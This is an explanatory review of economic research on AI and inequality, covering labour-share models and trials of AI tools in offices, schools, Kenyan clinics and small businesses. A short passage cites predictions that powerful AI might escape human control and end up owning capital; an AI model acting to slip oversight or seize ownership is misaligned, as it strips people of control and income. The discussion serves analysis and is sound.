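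Trammell and Patel worry that family trusts and longer lives could stop fortunes from breaking up. In the simplest version of this model, that would keep the same families rich for longer but would not make top incomes more unequal in the long run, because returns would also fall. The capital share matters more, because inequality among the rich equals the net capital share in that version. A share close to 100 percent would therefore leave almost everything to a tiny group. Moll and colleagues don't examine a share that high, but the result is consistent with Trammell and Patel's conclusion.

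### Whether people will keep paying for human work

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, doubts that paid work will disappear. In *AI and the Human Condition* (January 2026), he points out that 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only 1 percent did two centuries later. Better-paid jobs that nobody had imagined replaced the old ones. Thompson expects people to keep wanting human podcasters, artists and lovers, and thinks plentiful AI art will make human art more valuable.

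Thompson also finds Trammell and Patel inconsistent. They assume that people who have everything they need will still mind that others have more. He argues that if people still feel envy in a world of abundance, they will also still want human attention, and others will be able to earn a living by providing it.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, has some experimental evidence for this. He told Patel about a study in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was one copy, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped sharply, while the price of the AI-made one stayed the same. Buyers seem to pay for a connection with the artist, and a mass-produced human print offers much less of that connection. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas considers an economy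 in which machines can make every existing commodity but human work survives.

Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives an example of tastes that would produce such an economy:

Satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services, and e is about 2.718. People get up to ten times as much satisfaction from machine-made goods, but tire of them as they get more. The table keeps human services at 1 and assumes that prices reflect what people would pay for a little more of each. The last row changes the example so that machines make new kinds of goods instead of more of the old ones.

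| Quantity of machine-made goods | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share, more of the same goods | 9% | 52% | 99% |
| Labour share, new kinds of goods | 9% | 2% | 1% |

The same increase in production can therefore give workers almost everything or almost nothing. Trammell expects people to spend the extra money on new kinds of goods. In his example, a Mongolian centuries ago who tried to predict the effects of automation might have expected people to get all the yogurt, yurts and horses they could use, and then to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

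Trammell's central prediction is that the labour share will approach zero, though he told Patel that it could go either way. He also accepts that the share might settle at a low level, such as below 5 percent, or that a few star entertainers might receive most of the remaining labour income.

Thompson's other objections are harder to test. He asks why it would matter who owns the robots if everyone could have whatever they wanted. According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks extreme inequality would be hard to justify even if everybody were rich. This disagreement is about values, but abundance would not automatically reach people with neither wages nor capital. They would depend on governments or charity.

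Thompson also finds it odd to assume that such powerful AI would stay under human control and obey today's property laws. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicts that AI systems will end up owning the capital because they will know better than people which new assets to buy. Trammell and Patel argue that ordinary people who are no longer needed for production might keep political power because they could still cause enough destruction to demand a say. Kulveit replies that weapons such as engineered viruses would threaten other people more than they would threaten a state run by machines. Trammell and Patel give no comparable argument for why human ownership would last.

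### Three scenarios for the labour share

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats AI software separately from the hardware it runs on. In its model, production requires both physical capital, such as robots and computer chips, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply, and neither input is much use without the other.

The analysis covers three scenarios. If AI remains a tool, production requires both people and software. Software becomes plentiful while people stay scarce, so software's share of income eventually shrinks to nothing and people keep theirs. Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone, but others still require people. Output grows much more than in the first scenario, and software's share may stay high for longer. But workers move into the remaining tasks, which come to limit output,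 and income is eventually divided as in the first scenario. Under full automation, production no longer requires people, and their share of income falls towards zero.

In the following example, physical capital initially receives 40 percent of income, people 50 percent and AI software 10 percent. The amount of software then grows a hundredfold. The elasticity of substitution between physical capital and thinking is 0.5. Between people and software, it is 0.5 when AI is a tool and 2 under full automation.

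| | Start | AI as a tool | Full automation, hardware keeps pace with thinking | Full automation, hardware only triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | 40% | 40% | 40% | 58% |
| People | 50% | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| AI software | 10% | under 1% | 40% | 28% |

Growiec and colleagues predict that physical capital will eventually receive all the income under full automation, because software is easy to copy while chips and robots are not. This requires the supply of thinking to grow faster than the hardware. But elsewhere in the paper they assume that both grow at the same rate in the long run, and their formula then keeps the hardware's share constant. Workers lose either way, but the relative growth rates affect whether the owners of data centres or the owners of AI models gain more.

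Partial automation in Growiec and colleagues' model is better for workers than Albrecht's middle scenario, in which capital's share of income could settle at 60 or 70 percent. Growiec and colleagues assume that some essential tasks will always need people. Albrecht lets machines replace people more easily across the economy, and capital stops accumulating only because returns fall too low.

### Disagreements about facts and about time

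Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could investigate, such as how quickly AI hardware loses value, whether people keep finding new uses for computing power, and how much extra customers will pay for a human doctor or tutor. Imas complains that almost nobody has collected such data, and proposes asking people to choose between versions of a service that differ in which parts a person does.

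Other disputes arise because people have different periods in mind. Imas says that Trammell is asking whether the labour share stays high in the limit, while his own question is what happens to spending and jobs in rich economies as AI makes commodities cheap. Both could be right, because the labour share could stay high for decades while some essential work still required people, then collapse once machines could do that work too. Albrecht's middle scenario could also be a stage on the way to Trammell and Patel's.

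The gap between family fortunes also depends on how long they grow. If one fortune grows by 6 percent a year and another by 4 percent, the ratio between them rises by 46 percent in 20 years but almost sevenfold in a century. At the much higher returns that Trammell and Patel expect, large differences could appear far sooner.

Nobody in this debate has established how long the transition to full automation would last. Albrecht assumes that the labour share won't reach zero within two decades, while Trammell and Patel give no date. If full automation came quickly, workers would have little time to buy capital with savings from their wages.

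## Experiments on who gains when office workers use AI

Whether AI narrows the pay gap between workers depends partly on whose work it improves most. Researchers can test this by giving AI to some people at random and comparing their work with that of people without it. Most of these trials have found skill levelling, meaning that weaker performers improved most. But the trials usually compared people in the same occupation or firm, where hiring had already removed much of the difference in education, so they provided little evidence about the gap between people with and without degrees.

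### An education gap in Argentina

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) by recruiting 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina through survey companies. The less educated group had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of a university or college course, or had never started one. The more educated group had completed more than half.

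Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliance shop. Something had gone wrong in the business, and an attached report contained the clues in text, a chart and a table. The participant had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

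Content counted for two thirds of each reply's score and writing for one third. An AI model graded the replies, and two economics students who graded a tenth of them by hand gave very similar marks. The table shows scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, with the average of the less educated group without AI set to zero.

| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
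|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Task score with AI | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the cause of the problem, without AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the cause of the problem, with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |
| Follow-up score, no AI earlier | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Follow-up score, AI earlier | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

AI closed three quarters of the gap in task scores between more and less educated people. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical more educated person would beat about 71 percent of the less educated group when neither had AI, but only about 55 percent when both did. Less educated people with AI also did far better than more educated people without it. With AI, only 13 percent of the less educated and 21 percent of the more educated reached the maximum score, so the scores did not simply bunch at the top.

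Everyone then had to explain the cause of the same problem to the boss, who had not yet read the email, and answer two multiple-choice questions about it, all without AI. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, so using it had not hurt their performance, unlike in some trials with students. But the more educated were again clearly ahead. The gap was smaller among people who had used AI earlier, though that could easily be due to chance. The questions came straight after the task, so they can't show whether anyone had learned a lasting skill.

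How long people had spent on the task mattered more. Among participants who asked the AI for help with much of it, those who spent longer than the median time scored 0.73 in the follow-up, and those who worked faster scored 0.07. The two groups' original replies had been equally good. But participants chose how long to spend, so the slower ones may have been more conscientious to begin with.

The chat logs help to explain why the gap narrowed. Both groups sent about three messages on average. About two thirds of users asked the AI to draft the reply, and 64 percent pasted its text in full. Much of the narrowing probably came from people handing in similar answers from the same AI. The remaining gap may reflect differences in how the two groups used it. More educated users gave the AI more detailed guidance on how to reason, were more likely to work through the problem in an organized way,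 and were 10 percentage points less likely to copy an answer whole.

### Customer service at Alibaba

People have more ways to use AI badly in a real workplace. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,940 customer service workers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, all of whom had been in the job for less than a year. They handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by chat, often serving several customers at once.

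For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen customer service workers an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Workers could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. On average, those with the assistant identified problems 7.9 percent faster and finished chats 1.1 percent sooner, and their customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant didn't change what workers were allowed to offer.

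The effect on ratings was small on average but differed greatly between workers. The next table groups workers by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment.

| Earlier customer ratings | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | no clear change | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 |
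| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | no clear change | −0.28 |

Among workers with the assistant, the average rating of the lowest fifth rose from 2.18 to 2.98, while that of the highest fifth fell from 4.01 to 3.85. The gap more than halved, partly because of that decline among the best workers. Benzell and Myers's model doesn't allow for such a decline, because people in the model use AI only for tasks that AI does better than they do.

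Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the way the best workers handled several chats at once. When these workers used it, they spent more time in other chats and took 9 percent longer to reply, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. They may have sensed that it didn't suit them, since they used it in only 18 percent of chats, compared with 39 percent for the lowest-performing fifth of workers.

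The estimates may exaggerate how much the gap in ratings narrowed. Ni and colleagues sorted workers into fifths using four weeks of ratings, which partly reflect luck, so the lowest fifth would probably have improved and the highest fifth slipped even without AI. Comparing workers with and without the assistant inside each fifth would remove this effect, but the paper's equations allow only for a time trend shared by all workers. The estimates also imply that using AI in every chat would raise the lowest fifth's ratings by 2.1 points, more than half the length of the scale. The fall in this group's chat times is more convincing, because workers weren't sorted by chat time.

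### The first trials

Earlier studies also usually found that AI narrowed performance gaps between workers. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent, and those who wrote worse without it gained more.

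In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2023) gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the AI, such as planning a new product, performance improved by about 43 percent among the weaker half of consultants and 17 percent among the stronger half. The researchers also set a business case designed to be too hard for the AI, in which consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants got it right, compared with 60 and 71 percent in the two groups with AI.

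Cruces and colleagues summarize two other large studies of people doing their ordinary jobs. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. Workers resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and novices resolved 30 to 34 percent more, but the rate barely changed among the most experienced. In the other study, which covered three trials with 4,867 software developers in total, developers completed 26 percent more tasks with a coding assistant, and the less experienced gained more.

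### When the stronger gain more

Records of programmers' work outside experiments suggest the opposite. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognize AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29 percent of the functions (small, self-contained blocks of code) that American developers contributed in the programming language Python.

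Daniotti and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing each of about 100,000 American developers with themselves at other times. A developer who went from using no AI to using it for 29 percent of functions made 3.6 percent more contributions. The increase was 6.2 percent among senior developers. There was no clear increase among those early in their careers, even though newcomers used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent among the most experienced. The researchers suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

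This is weaker evidence about cause and effect than a trial, because nobody assigned AI at random. A developer might use more AI in a quarter when they had more work to do anyway. The number of contributions doesn't measure their quality, and the data cover only public Python projects.

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) reports a small randomized trial in which 142 students at two Spanish universities held short one-on-one debates about economic policy, such as whether the state should set rents. After a first round without AI, half the students received 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare. Three experienced judges scored a recording of each debate without knowing the purpose of the study.

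On average, ChatGPT made no clear difference. Among students with merit scholarships, though, those with ChatGPT scored 33.8 out of 50 and those without it scored 30.2. Among the other students, the scores were 31.0 with ChatGPT and 30.5 without it. The scholarship result comes from only about 21 people, but the pattern was similar when Roldán-Monés compared students who had done well in the first round with those who had done badly.

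The judges' marks for separate skills suggest a reason. ChatGPT helped weaker students state their position more clearly but did not make their evidence more credible, whereas the scholarship students improved strongly on that measure. In early 2023 ChatGPT often invented facts and references, and students in a live debate could not paste in its answers. They had to recognize which of its arguments would survive a rebuttal.

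### Whether the user has to judge the answer

Roldán-Monés proposes that AI evens out people's performance when they can copy its answer, and favours stronger people when they have to choose what to use from it and respond to others. The Argentine task fits this, since everything needed for a good reply was in the report and most people pasted what the AI wrote. The consultants' misleading case shows the risk of relying on an answer that is plausible but wrong.

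How clearly a task is defined may also matter. Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveling Up or Leveling Down?*, argue that ill-defined tasks make different mental demands from the well-defined ones in most earlier research, and that this helps reconcile the mixed findings. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues sort tasks by how much knowledge and context they require, how clear the goal is, and how much their parts depend on one another. In their review, novices tended to gain more on simple tasks, but results for complex ones were mixed. More than 70 percent of the experiments they reviewed tested simple tasks, so the research as a whole probably makes AI look more equalizing than it is in professional work.

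A hypothetical example shows how much workers' gains from AI depend on its errors. Suppose that, as in Argentina, a weaker worker can solve 50 percent of problems alone and a stronger one 65 percent. Both start from the AI's answer. The weaker worker notices one in five of its mistakes and the stronger one notices four in five. When they notice a mistake, they solve the problem as well as they would have alone.

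| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| AI is right 90% of the time | 91% | 95% | 4 points |
| AI is right 50% of the time | 55% | 76% | 21 points |

AI can narrow or widen the gap between two people's results depending on how reliable it is, even if their ability to check its work stays the same. More accurate AI could therefore narrow the gap on tasks where it used to favour experts. But it could also lead people to attempt harder tasks, where it again makes frequent mistakes.

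This doesn't fully explain the results for developers. Novices gained more in the three trials but showed no measurable gain in the GitHub data, although both groups were writing software. Their work may have differed, because companies often give juniors well-defined tasks while contributors to public projects choose their own. The studies' methods may instead explain the different results, in which case the trials deserve more weight. Like the debating study, a trial with small businesses in Kenya found that stronger performers gained more.

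### Agents that do the whole task

Most of these studies tested assistants that answer questions or suggest text. An AI agent instead carries out a series of steps itself, such as writing, running and correcting a program, while the user gives instructions and reviews the result. If anyone can ask an agent for a finished product, differences in skill might seem to matter even less.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues gave 54 computer science students a quiz on web programming and 50 minutes to build a variant of noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

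Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements than those with the chatbot. Among chatbot users, the more skilled students built better games. Quiz scores did not predict how well agent users did, so by this measure the agent removed the advantage of greater skill.

The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as what a function did and how changing it would affect the game. Agent users did much worse than chatbot users, and in both groups the students with better quiz scores understood more. So the novices with agents made games as good as the experts' but knew less about how their games worked.

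Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their game using only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from a more complete game. Among students whose first version was equally good, agent users did worse. The sample was small, and most agent users had scored highly on the first task, which left little room for differences in skill to show. Even so, the study shows a problem with judging people by their finished work, because a teacher or employer who saw only the games could not have told which students understood them.

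In paid work, hidden mistakes can matter more than missing features. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals, including designers and data scientists, attempt a hiring test that a large American software company had used. The participants had half an hour and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left.

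The instructions mentioned this gap, but an agent left to itself obscured it. For example, it might label people with few meetings as likely leavers and then use the number of meetings to predict that label. The model would appear more than 90 percent accurate but could not predict who would leave. Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 made this kind of error.

People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in invalid work. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's output, so they had finished less after 30 minutes. A manager who counted completed sections would have rated the delegators higher. Ma and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses for larger studies, since 20 people are too few to show how common the pattern is.

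The time limit may also have favoured delegation. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that AI levels performance when time is short but helps experts more when time is unlimited. They also cite a trial in which AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 20 percent, although the developers believed it had made them 20 percent faster. According to Balepur and colleagues, the researchers who ran that trial have since acknowledged flaws such as selection bias, meaning its participants or tasks may not have been typical.

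### From better work to better pay

None of these trials measured whether the workers who narrowed the gap later earned more. The Argentine trial paid up to about $18 for good work, but participants competed only against people with the same level of education and the same access to AI. In each of these groups, a third received the full amount, a third half and a third nothing. The less educated participants with AI therefore earned no more on average than those without it, although their work was far better. The researchers chose this rule for simplicity and fairness, but it illustrates how a payment scheme can prevent better work from raising income.

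Who gains within a firm also depends on how much work there is. If customer-support staff resolve 15 percent more problems per hour, the same number of problems takes 13 percent fewer hours. The employer could cut jobs instead of raising pay, or pass the savings on to customers. Daniotti and colleagues note that AI may reduce the market price of code, which would benefit buyers at the expense of programmers.

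Access to AI is also less equal in ordinary life than in a trial that assigns it at random. *Will AI Democratize Skills?*, an article in The Bhutanese by the researchers behind the Argentine trial, argues that the effect on inequality will depend less on the technology than on the companies and institutions that shape its use. That is plausible, but the trial could not test it because everyone worked under the same rules.

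If AI helps less educated people write replies as good as graduates' replies, a company could hire more people without degrees. But most participants in the Argentine trial pasted the AI's reply unchanged, so a company might instead let the AI answer emails without a worker. The trial can't show which option employers will choose, because it took place outside any firm. Alibaba's experiment can't show the later effects on pay and employment, because the company gave the assistant to all its customer service workers the day after the experiment ended, which left no comparison group.

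## Experiments in schools, clinics and small businesses

Rich families can pay for private tutors, specialist doctors and business consultants. AI can offer a cheap version of each, so it might help poor people more than it helps office workers. Researchers have tested this in randomized trials, several of them in Africa. The effect on inequality depends on how much people gain on average and on who gains most.

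### AI tutors in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

In 1984 the education researcher Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor outperformed those in ordinary classes by two standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 98 percent of the class. Few school systems can afford a tutor for every child.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested a chatbot as a cheaper form of tutoring. Students aged about 15 volunteered at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, and a lottery gave 657 of them places in an after-school English programme. Twice a week for six weeks, pairs of students shared a computer and talked to Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A teacher supplied an opening prompt telling the chatbot to act as a tutor instead of giving answers, then walked around the room to keep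 students on task. The 671 students who lost the lottery had only their normal lessons.

The lottery winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English on a pencil-and-paper test and 0.21 higher on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work. The programme cost about $48 per student, and each additional student would have cost about $9.

De Simone and colleagues equate the English gain with a year and a half of ordinary schooling. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that such figures look so large because they seem to rest on an estimate that a year of school in poorer countries raises literacy by only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. On that estimate, even a modest gain equals more than a year of school.

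The trial has some weaknesses. About 36 percent of the winners and 50 percent of the losers never took the final test, although the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Leaving out the largest school cut the gain in the overall score, which also covered computers and AI, from 0.31 to 0.16. The winners also had up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, which might have helped them even without AI. De Simone and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little.

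Students at every level gained, but those with better earlier exam results and those from better-off homes gained more. For many of the poorer students, this was one of their first experiences with a computer. Girls gained more than boys, though this may reflect the results of one girls' school that had started out behind the others.

A trial in Sierra Leone tested a chatbot without adding teaching time. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the organization Fab AI, covered 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms. For about eight weeks, half the classrooms spent half their maths lessons using Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. The other classrooms had their usual lessons. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the Gemini classrooms, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile.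 The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance, and an outside firm scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

Again, the stronger students gained more. The effect was 0.195 larger for each standard deviation higher a student started. A student who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below would gain about 0.06. The researchers suspect that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held some students back.

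### Whether poor countries gain more

AI tutoring could widen gaps within a school and still narrow the gap between poor and rich countries, but only if students in poor countries gained more from it. Trials in different places allow a rough comparison. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) tested an AI tutor called Medly on students revising for GCSE science, an exam British students usually take at 16. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured results mostly in supervised exams on paper. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the online learning site Khan Academy, for two years in Tennessee. The table also includes a trial in Ghana of Rori, a maths tutor that works through WhatsApp.

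| Trial | Size | Subject | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, Rori | 637 students | Maths | 0.36 |
| Nigeria, Copilot | 1,328 students | English | 0.24 |
| Sierra Leone, Gemini | 1,763 students | Maths | 0.26 |
| Britain, Medly | 929 students | Science | 0.33 |
| Universities, instructors' own designs | 19 universities | Various | 0.32 |
| Tennessee, Khanmigo | 18 schools | Maths | 0.06 to 0.08 |

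The trials used different tests and lasted for different periods, so small differences between their results mean little. Nearly a third of the British students also dropped out before the final test. Still, the African students did not clearly gain more than the British or university students. If everyone got an AI tutor, students in poorer countries might learn more without catching up with those in richer ones.

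AI would narrow the gap more if it gave poorer students something that only richer students have now, such as a private tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a small British trial in which 165 students got help with maths by chat. Those helped by Google's LearnLM model did at least as well as those helped by human tutors. But an expert tutor checked each of the model's messages before the student saw it, and changed about a quarter of them by more than a character or two. That supervision would be too expensive for families who can't afford a tutor.

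### Tutors that give answers and tutors that students ignore

AI can also leave students worse off. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Türkiye by Bastani and colleagues (2024), in which students practised maths with GPT-4 over four sessions. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did better in practice, but once they lost access to it, they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. Both versions used the same AI model, so the trial is unusually direct evidence that a tool's design can change who benefits from it.

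Adults can lose out in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI did worse on a quiz afterwards. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that people did worse at maths and reading after they lost access to AI. The Argentine trial found no such loss, but its follow-up questions covered a problem participants had just dealt with, not a subject they were trying to learn.

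Withholding answers can instead discourage students from using a tutor. Khanmigo coaches students rather than solving problems for them, and Oreopoulos and Low found that students rarely used it. Almost all tried it, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in just 17 percent of exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The small gains in Tennessee were similar to those from Khan Academy's exercises without AI.

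Gemini also withheld answers in Sierra Leone, giving direct solutions in only about 2 percent of its messages, yet 69 percent of students used it for the full 12 hours the researchers requested. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that the share of questions seeking solutions fell from 25 percent in the first week to 10 percent in the last. A likely reason students used Gemini more than in Tennessee is that the conversation with it was the main activity of the lesson, and teachers planned it and led a discussion afterwards. Students in Tennessee could do their exercises without opening the chat.

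### Skill at using AI

The stronger students in Nigeria and Sierra Leone may have gained more because they knew more about the subject or because they were better at using the chatbot. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) tried to separate these two explanations. In the experiment, 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, were asked to spend three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except large language models.

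The ChatGPT users earned 56 percent of the available points in the final exam, compared with 48 percent for the others. Skill at using AI predicted who gained most from ChatGPT. Anand and Idan define this skill as writing precise prompts, checking the answers and refining the questions. Beginners gained more than advanced students only if they had this skill. Neither university grades nor earlier knowledge of the subject clearly predicted who gained most.

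The finding needs confirmation. Anand and Idan list this skill as self-rated, but later say they inferred it from students' behaviour. The students were also studying language models, so those who were good at using them may have had a head start in understanding them. And in a trial this small, grades could matter without showing a clear effect.

Beginners using ChatGPT scored 45 percent if they received a list of essential topics in a suggested order, and 38 percent if they didn't. Scores were less spread out among those with the list, with a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22, and it seemed to help students with weak AI skills most. The evidence is weak, and the list may have helped only by telling students what would be in the exam. But an extra hour of study each day made no difference, so guidance may help struggling students more than extra time alone.

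### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

In Kenya, many patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, instead of a doctor. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reads the officer's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and costs about 4 cents per patient to run.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave an AI decision-support tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. They followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between officers and for the different numbers of patients the two groups saw at each clinic, they estimated about five fewer failures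 per 1,000 patients with AI. But this difference could easily have been due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more.

In the trial, experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had AI. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics also found fewer errors. But the experts judged the written record, and a tool that comments on an officer's notes could improve the notes more than the care. The trial found no clear change in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, treated high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition.

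Officers often failed to act on good advice. The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. They considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 percent of cases, but officers followed it fully in only 20 percent and ignored it in 23 percent. In 72 percent of the cases, the experts thought the officer's decision to follow the advice or not was unjustified. Presenting alerts better or training officers more might therefore help patients more than making the model more accurate.

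Some patients may have benefited greatly even though the average hardly moved. In Nairobi, the tool prompted a clinical officer to listen for a heart defect in an infant that she says she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026). Such cases are rare, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital stays. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, so the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards.

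AI Consult supports clinicians rather than replacing them. People who can't reach a clinic might ask a chatbot directly, but in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for a diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care. Ranji thinks clinicians are still better than chatbots at getting useful information from patients.

### A business adviser on WhatsApp

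The clearest case of AI widening a gap comes from small businesses in Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. Half got a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got a standard business guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. The researchers surveyed the owners about their revenue and profits three times before the trial and four times in the first two months or so after it began.

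On average, the assistant had no clear effect. Otis and colleagues then split the owners into two halves by their earlier revenue and profits. In the Management Science version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant lowered the weaker half's performance by nearly 10 percent and may have raised the stronger half's by over 15 percent. The loss and the difference between the halves remain statistically significant after correcting for testing several hypotheses at once, but the gain is less certain.

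Suppose one owner makes 5,000 shillings a month and another makes 40,000. If profits changed by these percentages, the first would make 4,500 and the second 46,000. The stronger business would then earn about 10 times as much as the weaker one, up from 8 times.

Otis and colleagues looked for the cause in the owners' messages and survey answers. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar numbers of questions on similar subjects, and the assistant gave them similar advice. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions. A computer model could not distinguish weaker owners from stronger ones by their questions. The difference lay in what the owners did with the suggestions.

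Among weaker owners, 39 percent of those without the assistant mentioned price cuts or advertising, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Advice to cut prices or advertise can be expensive to follow. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10 percent price cut halves the profit on each sale, so the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same. Stronger owners more often made changes that suited their own business. For example, one found another source of power during blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

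This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result. Nobody independently checked whether price cuts were wrong for the owners who made them, and advertising may have paid off after the surveys ended. In an earlier version of the paper, Otis and colleagues suggested instead that weaker owners asked for help with harder tasks.

The result does fit the idea that AI favours stronger people when they have to choose which of its advice to use. In the clinics, most of the serious alerts that experts reviewed contained good advice, so officers could have done better by following it more often. The business owners received a mixture of good and bad advice and had to know which suggestions to reject. Experience with chatbots didn't obviously help, since owners who already used ChatGPT every week gained no more than the rest. This suggests that knowledge of the business mattered more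 than the skill that Anand and Idan emphasize.

About 90 percent of participants had at least started college, and they had to answer a Facebook advertisement to take part, so the weaker owners were not necessarily among Kenya's poorest people. The results come from mostly educated people with phones, and those with less schooling could find the advice even harder to judge.

### Computers, electricity and human help

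The trials reached people who already had some of what AI requires. De Simone and colleagues chose Nigerian schools that had computer labs, but power cuts and internet failures still interrupted sessions. *Teaching with Gemini* describes how a field monitor at each of the 12 trial schools in Sierra Leone charged the devices and fixed technical problems. A government that bought only the chatbot would leave out the schools with the least equipment, which probably serve many of the poorest children.

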